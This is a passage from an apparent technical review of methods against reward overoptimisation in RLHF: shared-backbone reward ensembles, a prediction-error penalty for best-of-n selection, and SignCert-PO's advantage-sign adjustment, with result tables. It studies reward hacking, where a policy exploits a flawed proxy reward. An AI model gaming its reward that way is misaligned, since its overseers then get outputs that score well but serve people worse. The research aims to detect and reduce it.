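Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, instead kept training the shared backbone along with three linear heads and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. In PPO with models of 1.3 billion parameters, this gave about the same gold reward as three separate reward models while using far fewer computing resources. This result does not show that three heads capture all the important uncertainty, because Eisenstein and colleagues' findings suggest that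 separate models fine-tuned from one pretrained model also share many of their errors.

The free constant for each prompt is also a problem when scores from different models or heads are combined. One head might score every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others, so its score would always be the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of each pair's scores.

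### Pessimistic best-of-n

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise responses whose hidden states are hard to predict. They start from an existing reward model that has already learned from preferences, and keep it frozen. A smaller network learns to predict the hidden state h at one of its layers, using answers that a three-billion-parameter Llama wrote to training problems from GSM8K. This takes prompts but no preference labels. If the network predicts ĥ for a new response, the adjusted score is

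r − λ|ĥ − h|²,

where λ now sets the strength of the penalty. Before combining the score and the error, Yu and colleagues put them on a common scale.

The table shows accuracy at the best value of n and at n = 512. The prediction network was trained only on GSM8K, so the other two tests use problems from outside its training data.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
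| Reward only | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward with penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Lowest prediction error only | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline at large n. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward and picking the most predictable response worked best, so using the reward made the selection worse. Yu and colleagues' examples suggest that this was partly because predictable answers followed the required format, while the reward model gave higher scores to long answers that did not. Badly formatted final answers may account for many of the errors, since accuracy on MATH-500 was also far below the 45.7% average for single answers in Guo and colleagues' tests of similar models on MATH.

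When the network learned to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's hidden states, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best setting of the original method. A larger prediction network had lower error, but using it led to worse answers being selected. Yu and colleagues suggest that it also predicted unusual responses too well. Their tests measured correctness, so they do not show how well the penalty works for human preferences.

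### Advantage-sign robustness

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on the direction of each update. In GRPO, this depends on the sign of the response's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. For a linear head, the advantage is w·d, where d is the response's hidden state minus the group's average. The smallest change to w that can reverse its sign has length

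Δ = |w·d| / |d|.

Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Here are three responses from a larger group, with w = (1, 0.8) and ε = 0.4:

| d | Advantage | Δ | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| (0, 2) | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.14 | −0.37 |

The third response scores slightly above average, but training now makes it less likely. Since Δ equals the length of w times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and d, the method mainly discounts responses that differ from the group in ways that don't affect the head's score. It does not need the reward model's training data, which developers who use someone else's model often lack. But it cannot identify which features that data covered. In the earlier example, only three comparisons covered the second feature, yet the response that differs in that feature keeps half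 its advantage.

The derivation holds the backbone fixed, but Ono and colleagues trained their reward models in full. They found that Δ still predicted which signs would survive random changes to all the model's weights, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The next table shows how often a gold reward model preferred the policy's response to a human-written one:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
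|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| GRPO variant without added protection | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble of three smaller reward models | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| BSPO, which changes reward-model training | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

SignCert-PO had the best result in two of these three settings and in all three tests with larger models, though some leads were small. Ono and colleagues used the gold model's win rates to choose every method's settings and gold labels to train the proxies, so the comparison is not fully independent. With a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.
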